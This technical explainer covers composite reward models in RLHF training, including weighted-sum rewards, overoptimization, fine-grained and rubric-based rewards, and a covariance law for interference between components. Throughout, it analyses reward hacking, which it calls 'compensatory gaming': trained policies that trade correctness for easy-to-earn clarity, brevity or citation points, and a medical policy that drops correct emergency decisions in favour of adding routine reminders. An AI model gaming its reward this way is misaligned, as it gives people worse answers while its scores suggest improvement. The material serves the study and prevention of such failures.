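# Constrained Optimization of Composite Reward Models in Language Model Training

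## Composite rewards and why a weighted sum goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Developers usually want answers to be helpful, harmless, accurate and not too long, so many score these qualities separately. Each score is a *component reward*, which can come from a learned model, a hand-written rule or another language model acting as a judge. Training raises a single number, the *composite reward*, which is usually the sum of the components, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

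The weighted sum is easy to write down and tune. But because of how RLHF works, it also goes wrong in ways that better weights only partly fix.

### Learning from comparisons

Training starts from a model that can already answer fairly well, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on answers that people wrote. This model is the *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the next action, and for a language model the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

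*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets out the rest of the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Every ranking yields a set of pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. A reward model $r$ takes in a prompt $x$ and a response and puts out one number. It trains on the pairs to make this loss small:

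$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, and the difference between the two scores comes to represent the log odds that a person would choose one response over the other. Because the loss depends only on this difference, adding five points to every score would leave it unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, so OpenAI shifted it until the scores of the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

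In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. The direction and size of each change depend on the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse a response or token scored than expected.

The two most common algorithms in this literature differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate network, the value function, to predict the reward, and computes each token's advantage from the gap between prediction and outcome. It also clips the objective, which discourages any single update from changing a token's probability by more than a set ratio. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the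 group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage of every token in that response. GRPO saves the memory a value network would use, but it requires sampling many responses per prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath's runs).

### The KL penalty

A reward model has only ever seen certain kinds of text. If training carries the policy far from that text, the scores may stop meaning much. Developers therefore keep track of how far the current policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_0$, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

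$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To estimate the KL divergence, we sample responses from the current policy, take the log of how many times more probable each one is under that policy than under the reference policy, and average the logs. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce.

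The *KL penalty* subtracts from the reward $\beta$ times the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the current and reference policies. If a response has probability 0.2 under the current policy and 0.02 under the reference policy, the log ratio is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.2 the response loses 0.46 points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs near those on which the reward model trained.

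### Adding the components up

With $n$ components the full reward for a response is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score on component $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back toward the reference policy. The weights do two jobs at once. They express how much the developer cares about each quality, and they convert between units, since a learned score in log odds and a rule that pays 0 or 1 have no common scale. In standard practice, as *SAW* (2026) notes, developers set the weights statically.

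Splitting the reward into separate components makes the priorities among them explicit and lets a developer retrain or replace one component without changing the others. With a single learned score, those priorities are implicit in the training data. For InstructGPT, labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data, but OpenAI asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations because it cared most about those.

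In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) list two 2022 projects among the early users of composite rewards. Ramamurthy and colleagues published the RL4LMs codebase, and Glaese and colleagues worked on the dialogue agent Sparrow. Moskovitz and colleagues use the RL4LMs set-up in their own experiments, where GPT-2, a small language model, reads a snippet of everyday conversation and produces the next line. The reward has two components. METEOR measures how closely the line matches what the human speaker said, in wording, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns the line the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 if not. The ordinary weighted sum in their comparison weights METEOR at 0.5 and intent at 1.0.

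### Overoptimization

Even a single reward model becomes unreliable if training optimizes against it hard enough. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with stronger and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested for this preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

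Human ratings cost too much to trace the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took people out of the experiment. They appointed a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and let it label 100,000 pairs of responses. From those labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score anything at almost no cost, they could watch true quality (true by stipulation) at every stage. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

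$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so their peak came later and stood higher, but they still had one.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the reward model scores length highly, even for answers far longer than people want. In their runs, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at any given distance from the reference policy. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

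In *overoptimization*, the reward keeps rising while the *reference score*, the measure of quality that training does not optimize, falls. The reference score can be human ratings, a stronger reward model or a set of held-out metrics. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this pattern recurs across alignment methods and model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, though without human raters and without training a policy by reinforcement learning.

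### What a fixed sum gets wrong

Put several such components into one sum and each has its own rise and fall. Moskovitz and colleagues list the difficulties that follow.

The weights suit only one training length. Developers run the training several times with different weights and keep those that give the best reference score at the end. This finds a mixture that leaves every component at a tolerable level after that many steps. If training runs longer, the components keep rising, some of them into the range where further increases make the text worse. Moskovitz and colleagues picked the best weights from ten initial runs of 128,000 steps, then trained for three times as long, and found the fixed sum less stable than a version that adjusted its weights during training. The evidence is slight, since they used three random seeds and one small model, and their reference score was an average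 of six text metrics that they had designed to rise and then fall as either component increased. The result shows that the problem can occur, but it is little guide to how often it does.

Stopping early works reasonably well for a single reward model if someone can keep checking the reference score. With a composite reward, it is also difficult because the components fail at different times. Each component has a value beyond which increasing it further does harm, which Moskovitz and colleagues call its proxy point. For example, a brevity score might stop tracking quality after 40,000 steps and a factuality score after 90,000. If training stops at 40,000 steps, the model has learned only part of what it could from the factuality score, but if training continues to 90,000, the model spends 50,000 steps making its answers too short to be useful. Stopping in between causes some of both problems.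 Lowering the weight on brevity might delay its failure until the two points roughly coincide, but the weights would then again depend on the training length.

Finally, the total does not show which component changed. In an invented example, the reward has three components, each averaged over a batch of responses.

| Component | Weight | Average before | Average after | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
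| Correctness | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Citations | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **1.15** | **+0.15** |

The total reward has risen by 15%, but the model now gets fewer answers right. Someone watching only the reward curve would think the run was going well. The policy update has the same limitation because it computes advantages from the total. Under GRPO, a wrong answer with tidy citations can score above its group's average, and the update then makes every token in that answer more likely, including the wrong ones.

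A heavier weight on correctness helps less than one might expect, because it only changes how much gain in the other components is needed to offset a loss of correctness, and no component has a guaranteed minimum. In this example, the other two components add 0.25 points between them while correctness drops by 0.10, so the change raises the total reward at any correctness weight below 2.5. Above 2.5, this change lowers the total, but another with a smaller loss of correctness or a larger gain in citations may still raise it.

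Such trade-offs are likely when one component is much easier to raise than another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a reward for an AI agent that combined answer correctness, at a weight of 1.00, with a bonus for grounding answers in sources and penalties for cost and redundancy. The combined reward produced better behavior than correctness alone. But the agent received the grounding bonus whether or not its answer was right, and it could earn points for looking like a good agent more easily than for being correct. A model can then offset losses on the hard component with gains on the easy ones, which is called *compensatory gaming*. The table's numbers are invented, but Lu and Jiang (2026) observed the same pattern in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, where accuracy fell while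 conciseness and clarity improved in several models, though not all.

### Pushing each component only as far as it is informative

Instead of guessing the weights in advance, we can set a target for each component at the value beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer. A component's weight rises while its score is below the target and falls once it gets there, so that the update can focus on the components that still lag. In the invented case, a required average of 0.60 for correctness would have raised that component's weight as soon as its score began to slip, regardless of the total. In constrained optimization, these weights are called Lagrange multipliers. Many PPO implementations of RLHF already adjust the weight on the KL divergence this way, raising $\beta$ when the policy drifts beyond a target and lowering it when the policy stays within. Moskovitz and colleagues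 propose doing the same for the component rewards. Their method requires finding where each component stops being informative, which takes at least some access to the reference score.

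## Splitting quality into separately scored errors and criteria

A developer can set a target only for a quality that has its own score, so the first choice is which qualities to score separately and how much text each score should cover. A false claim sits in one sentence, a repetition may fill only a clause, and missing information has no position in the text. If the whole response is given a single score after its last token, the developer cannot tell from that score which of these errors occurred or where.

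*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, which uses a separate reward model for each kind of error. Each model scores text at the level of detail where its error occurs.

### Paying after every sentence

A finer grain can help even when there is only one kind of error. In their simplest experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language. The Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), and the ordinary reward is 1 minus the score of the finished text. The sentence-level version calls the classifier after every sentence and pays the drop in toxicity since the previous one:

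$$r_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Here $P$ is the classifier's score and $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. If we add up the rewards for each sentence, the intermediate scores cancel and the total depends only on the toxicity of the finished text. The two rewards rank finished texts in the same order and differ only in when the model receives them.

Toxicity fell further with a reward after each sentence than with a single reward at the end. The highest toxicity score among four sampled continuations per prompt averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward, and 0.081 with per-sentence rewards. Per-sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent by an automatic measure. But Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the result mainly shows that per-sentence rewards optimized Perspective's score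 more efficiently, and it is weaker evidence about what people would find offensive.

### Marking errors in long answers

In the main experiment, with three kinds of error, a model reads a question and some Wikipedia passages and writes a short paragraph in reply. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers, then sampled one answer from it for each of the remaining training and development questions.

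Fifteen crowd workers, selected through a qualification task, marked the errors. They highlighted the shortest possible span for each error and gave it one label. If a span was irrelevant, they did not check its facts, so no span counted as two errors. They also marked any passage sentence containing information the answer should have included, then rewrote the answer to fix all the problems.

| Error type | Unit that receives a score | Agreement between two workers |
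|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% |

The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they mostly agreed on whether a given clause or sentence contained one, and Wu and colleagues chose the units accordingly. The percentages are raw agreement, which somewhat overstates the workers' consistency because it includes agreement by chance. For instance, the workers called 75% of the answers incomplete, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

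### One reward model per error type

All three reward models start from Longformer, a network designed for long inputs. The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, with a separator token before each part of a sentence. At each separator, the model predicts whether the part that follows contains an error. The reward is +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error".

The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences, but its input also includes the passages, which are needed to check facts. Its training data excludes sentences in which the workers marked only irrelevance, because the workers had not checked the facts in those sentences and counting them as correct would have introduced false labels.

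Completeness needed a different approach, a reward model trained on pairs of answers with the comparison loss that standard RLHF uses. A matching procedure, rather than people, compared the answers. It linked each part of the worker's corrected answer, and of four new answers from the language model, to the passage sentence it most resembled. It then ranked new answers higher when their linked sentences overlapped more with the corrected answer's.

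The same workers also ranked whole answers, and a fourth reward model trained on those preferences predicted the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The completeness model got 70.9% of its pairs right, while the classifiers reached 69.6% accuracy on relevance and 77.8% on facts. The completeness model's training pairs came from an automatic rule, which may be easier to predict than people's overall opinions. Still, a model this inaccurate is a poor basis for training, and the result supports the view that people find it hard to weigh several kinds of error at once in a long text.

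### How the rewards enter the advantage

The separate scores come together at the level of tokens. The reward for token $a_t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Reward model $k$ divides the response into $L_k$ segments, and segment $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each segment's score is assigned to its last token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The final term is the KL penalty, applied at each token.

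PPO then computes the advantage of each token from the rewards that follow it:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

Here $V$ is the value function, and the bracket is its prediction error at token $t'$. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of prediction errors at later tokens. Wu and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 0.95$. With that value and $\gamma = 1$, a prediction error 20 tokens ahead is weighted at 36%, and one 100 tokens ahead at less than 1%.

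Suppose the second sentence of a three-sentence answer is false. The factuality model puts its penalty at the end of that sentence. The sum of rewards for a token in the third sentence starts after that point, so it excludes the penalty, while the tokens just before the penalty are penalized most. With a single reward at the end of the answer, the tokens of the third sentence are closest to the reward and may be penalized instead, unless the value function has already learned to recognize the false sentence.

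A component's influence on the total reward depends on the length of the text units it scores as well as on its weight. The main runs used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. An answer with eight scored clauses and four sentences can therefore earn up to 2.4 points for relevance but only 2.0 for facts, even though facts have the larger weight. Switching a component from sentences to clauses can roughly double its influence without any change to its weight.

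### Results against a single preference reward

Wu and colleagues trained one policy on the three error models and another on the preference model, with three runs each, and had the workers assess answers to 200 test questions. The three-model policy gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. It also made fewer factual errors. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the preference-model policy made fewer factual errors too, but it produced more irrelevant and repetitive text. Training on the separate rewards avoided this increase.

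On overall quality, the workers favored the three-model policy on 61 questions (30.5%) and the preference policy on 49 (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The reward models' scores agree in direction with the human assessments. They rated 81.6% of sentences free of factual errors under the three-model policy, 78.1% under the preference policy and 74.9% before reinforcement learning. But training optimized for these scores, so the human assessments count for more.

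The evidence for separate scoring is fairly good for particular errors but limited for overall quality. The experiment also changes the granularity and the error types together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Changing the weights and removing components

Wu and colleagues next varied the relevance weight and held the other two weights fixed. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. The share of clauses that the relevance model accepted fell from 63.7% to 42.5%, while the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. Completeness also rose. The relevance model penalizes background material, much of which the policy copies from the passages, where it is usually correct. A heavier relevance weight therefore favors short, direct answers with less support.

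They also trained with one reward model left out at a time. The table below includes ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer. Training did not optimize for ROUGE, so it can serve as a rough reference score.

| Reward model removed | Clauses rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 44.3 | 102 |
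| Relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 38.5 | 179 |
| Factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 43.6 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, while without the factuality model it answered directly and often wrongly. For example, when asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, it answered about $2 billion, which the passage gives as the cost of the entire disaster, including victims' compensation. Each removal lowered ROUGE, but only removing the relevance model lowered it by much.

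### From error types to rubrics

The three error types had to suit every question, whereas a *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a judge checks a response against it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the reward as the familiar weighted sum, with criteria that change from prompt to prompt. The reward used in training is generally coarser again, because the judge may check 20 criteria but the results are combined into one number per response.

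Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built such rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number in science. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer, wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, and labeled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two essential criteria are that the response applies the right formula and recommends about 150 milliequivalents. Important criteria include showing the calculation step by step and using the patient's data correctly.

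They turned the rubric into a reward in two ways. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge returns 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, whose weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81, even though it doesn't answer the question. A response that gives the right dose but leaves out the step-by-step calculation, the patient's data and the optional remark scores only 0.68.

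In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric with its importance labels and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to set numerical weights, because the judge decides how much each failure matters.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model each way and got the strongest results overall from implicit aggregation. Rubrics helped even when the output was a single rating. On 1,000 held-out cases from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, a model trained on rubric-guided ratings scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on the same kind of rating without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required.

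### Summing the items or judging the whole

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares the two kinds of aggregation more strictly. Its medical experiment trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO three times with each kind, using the same prompts and criteria. A different judge then scored coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is based on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness, the reference score here, is based on a separate set of physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

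| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Explicit aggregation | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Implicit aggregation | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Explicit aggregation raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Implicit aggregation raised coverage further and recovered about 38% of the lost appropriateness. The pattern held with an 8-billion-parameter model. Tripling the weight of critical criteria in the explicit sum and removing credit for formatting and duplicates still left appropriateness at 25.3. The paper attributes the loss to compensatory gaming.

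Implicit aggregation still left appropriateness well below its starting point, and in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss. It also changes two things at once, since the judge replaces pass-or-fail verdicts with a ten-point scale and determines each criterion's weight. The reference score is also imperfect. The evaluating judge agreed with physicians' labels about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), but did noticeably worse on complex responses.

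Scoring criteria one by one lets independent errors average out, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out. If the judge's error on each of $M$ equally weighted criteria has variance $\tau^2$, the error in their average has variance $\tau^2/M$. With 25 criteria, the typical error is a fifth of that on a single criterion. Averaging does not reduce errors that the criteria share, such as a judge's bias toward long answers. *Halo effects*, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others, also cause shared errors, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time.

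An overall verdict also gives little information about any one criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) estimates that, with $K$ equally weighted criteria, a single comparison of two whole responses gives roughly $1/K^2$ as much information about the quality gap on one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. With ten criteria, that is about 1%.

These arguments concern how precisely a judge can measure each criterion, but the medical policy went wrong because the sum rewarded the wrong mix of criteria. More precise verdicts would not have changed that. Implicit aggregation also leaves no separate averages on which a developer could set a floor or a ceiling. A developer who wants constraints has to keep the separate verdicts and find a better way to combine them than a plain sum.

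### When to add a component

A new component should catch an error that the existing ones miss. The most direct check is to train with and without it and compare the reference score. Including relevance clearly raised the score in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Gunjal and colleagues found no gain from pitfall criteria in one test, where the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without them. They suspect that language models are bad at guessing which mistakes a policy will make. Scoring should also account for dependence between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a plain sum treats a rubric as an unordered checklist, even when one criterion only makes sense if the response meets another.

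The component also needs a reliable score. If two people cannot agree on whether an error is present, a reward model has no stable target to learn. Scoring a coarser unit may fix this, as it did for error spans. The kind of mistake the reward model makes matters as well as the rate. When Wu and colleagues examined 20 errors by their relevance model, all of them concerned background information rather than direct answers. Random mistakes add noise, but a policy can learn to exploit consistent ones. Here it could gain reward by dropping useful background.

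Finally, the scale has to be comparable with those of the other components. Equal weights do not guarantee this, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show for judges that return a continuous score. They write the score on criterion $k$ as

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 if not, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The *reward gain* $\Delta_k$ is the average difference in score between meeting the criterion and failing it. A criterion with weight $w_k$ therefore influences the total by $w_k \Delta_k$. With one judge, the gains averaged 22 and had a standard deviation of about 9, so a criterion one standard deviation above the average counted two and a half times as much as one the same distance below.

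Fan and colleagues tried to correct for unequal gains by dividing each score by its gain, but this made the ranking worse even with the true labels available. The share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that a small gain often means the judge can barely tell success from failure, and dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses worked better. A developer might also take a very small gain as a sign that the criterion needs rewording, or a better judge, before it goes into the reward.

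### What each component costs

Marking all the errors in one answer took Wu and colleagues' workers about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as ranking four answers by overall preference. Defining the error types, writing instructions and finding careful workers costs more, and a new task may require all of it again. With rubrics, a language model can do much of this work, but it needs good reference answers. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, training on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without references.

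Scorers differ in how much compute they need. The three small reward models added only about 1% to training time, although they took up extra memory. Language-model judges need more compute. The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sampled 8 responses to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps, or 153,600 responses in total. Judging each response on 25 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion, would take 3.84 million requests. The judge instead read the whole rubric at once and returned a verdict on every item, which takes one request per response but gives less protection against halo effects. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of requests by using a statistical model from educational testing to choose which criteria to judge, and reports results competitive with ordinary GRPO.

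Tuning time grows fastest as reward components are added. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight and searched over the other two. One run took about 15 hours on two GPUs. With five values for each free weight, a grid search over three components takes 25 runs, or about 375 hours. A fourth component raises that to 125 runs and about 1,875 hours.

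## Checking whether components agree, conflict or can be traded off

With a separate score for each quality, a developer can check how the components affect one another before combining them. Some pairs rise together, so training on one also improves the other. Other pairs conflict, because responses that do well on one component tend to do badly on the other. A high score on one component can also make up for a low score on another in the total, so a model can score well overall while doing poorly on whichever is harder to raise.

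### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, a response that loses one point on component A keeps the same total if it gains $w_A/w_B$ points on component B. This exchange rate stays the same however low A has already fallen. That is reasonable for qualities the developer would trade, such as a little brevity for a little clarity, but not when no amount of B makes up for a failure on A.

Suppose a medical rubric has a weight of 3 on deciding correctly whether the patient needs emergency care, and a weight of 1 on each of six routine reminders, such as drinking enough water. One wrong decision then costs as much as three missing reminders. A policy that decides correctly 60% of the time and includes each reminder 30% of the time has an expected reward of

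$$\frac{3(0.6) + 6(0.3)}{9} = 0.40$$

If correct decisions drop to 20% and each reminder rises to 90%, the reward goes up to 0.67. Raising each reminder to 50% would have been enough to offset the loss.

The sum also doesn't account for how hard each criterion is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a correct decision takes clinical reasoning the model may lack, while adding a reminder to stay hydrated takes almost no learning beyond pretraining. If both earn fixed rewards, the easiest way to increase the total is to add reminders. This is an argument about incentives and doesn't prove that any particular training run will turn out this way.

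When a judge returns continuous scores, the exchange rate also depends on the reward gains that Fan and colleagues measured, so it becomes $w_A\Delta_A / (w_B\Delta_B)$. Converting each score to pass or fail restores the intended rate but leaves many responses tied.

### The covariance law

We can use the exchange rate to find which trades would raise the total. To predict which of them will occur during training, we also need to know which responses the model currently produces. Lu and Jiang derive a simple condition for whether a component will rise or fall at the next update.

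Take one prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the current policy and $s(y)$ its combined score. Lu and Jiang idealize an update as choosing the new distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s(y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is about $1+\eta s$, so the new probability is approximately

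$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average combined score. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. To get the change in component $m$, we multiply by its score $r_m(y)$ and sum over all responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_m, s) + O(\eta^2)$$

Averaging over prompts gives the *local covariance law*. At first order, a component improves if its covariance with the combined score is positive and declines if the covariance is negative. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

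$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m\,\mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j\neq m} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first term is the component's own contribution and is never negative. The other terms can outweigh it if the component is negatively correlated with other components that have enough weight. A hard component is especially vulnerable to this because its variance is low. If only 5% of responses pass it, its variance is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for a component that half of them pass.

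For a component scored pass or fail, the covariance also equals $f(1-f)$ times the average total of the passing responses minus that of the failing ones, where $f$ is the share of responses that pass. So we can check whether correct responses have a higher total on average than wrong ones. In this invented example, the model samples eight responses to one math problem, four of them correct, and the three components each have a weight of 1.

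| Average score | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Clarity | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Brevity | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **1.50** | **1.75** |

The covariance of correctness with the total reward is $0.25 \times (1.50 - 1.75) = -0.0625$, so the update makes correct answers less likely. Raising the weight on correctness above 1.25 would make the covariance positive.

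But the weight that works now may not work later, because the covariance between components depends on the current policy's responses. Early in training, wrong answers might also be long and unfinished, so correctness, clarity and brevity rise together. Once the model reliably writes tidy, finished answers, its responses may differ mainly in whether they are long, careful solutions or quick guesses. The covariance between correctness and brevity can then turn negative without any change in the weights. This can happen even if some possible response would score well on every component.

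Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Lu and Jiang show that a component is still guaranteed to improve if the part of the update that clipping removes is small relative to that component's expected gain.

### A two-response example

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that can give only two responses to a prompt, one good and one bad by the standard of component $m$. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the bad response after $t$ updates. Each update multiplies the odds of the bad response by the same factor, so after $t$ updates

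$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\eta t g}$$

where $g$ is the bad response's total minus the good one's.

If the bad response has the higher total reward, its probability approaches 1 and component $m$ falls at every step. For example, suppose the good response is correct but long and untidy and has a total reward of 1, while the bad one is wrong but clear and brief and has a total reward of 2. If $\eta = 0.5$ and the bad response starts with a probability of 10%, training goes as follows.

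| Updates | Probability of bad response | Expected correctness | Expected total | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.58 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.94 | −0.05 |

The covariance here is $-p_t(1-p_t)$. At the start, the law predicts that correctness will fall by $0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.045$ in one update, while the exact fall, which includes higher-order terms, is 0.055. After ten updates, when the model almost never gives the good response, the covariance is close to zero again, so a small covariance can mean that most of the loss in correctness has already happened.

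### Training alone and training together

*Interference* is a fall in one component while the combined score and other components rise. Lu and Jiang count a fall as interference only if it exceeds both the noise between evaluations and 15% of the component's range during the run, and another component improves after the peak. They chose 15% after seeing the results, because it lies between the drops under accuracy-only training (at most 11%) and those under joint training (at least 23%).

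Their main test uses a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The three rewards are simple rules, which avoids noise from a judge. Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference. Clarity is 1 if the response marks a final answer and shows its steps. Two list items, or two words such as "first" and "then", count as showing steps. Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average of all training responses so far. As responses get shorter, that average falls and the requirement gets stricter.

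Lu and Jiang trained the model on each reward alone and on all three with equal weights, with three seeds each.

| Training reward | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.020 | | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
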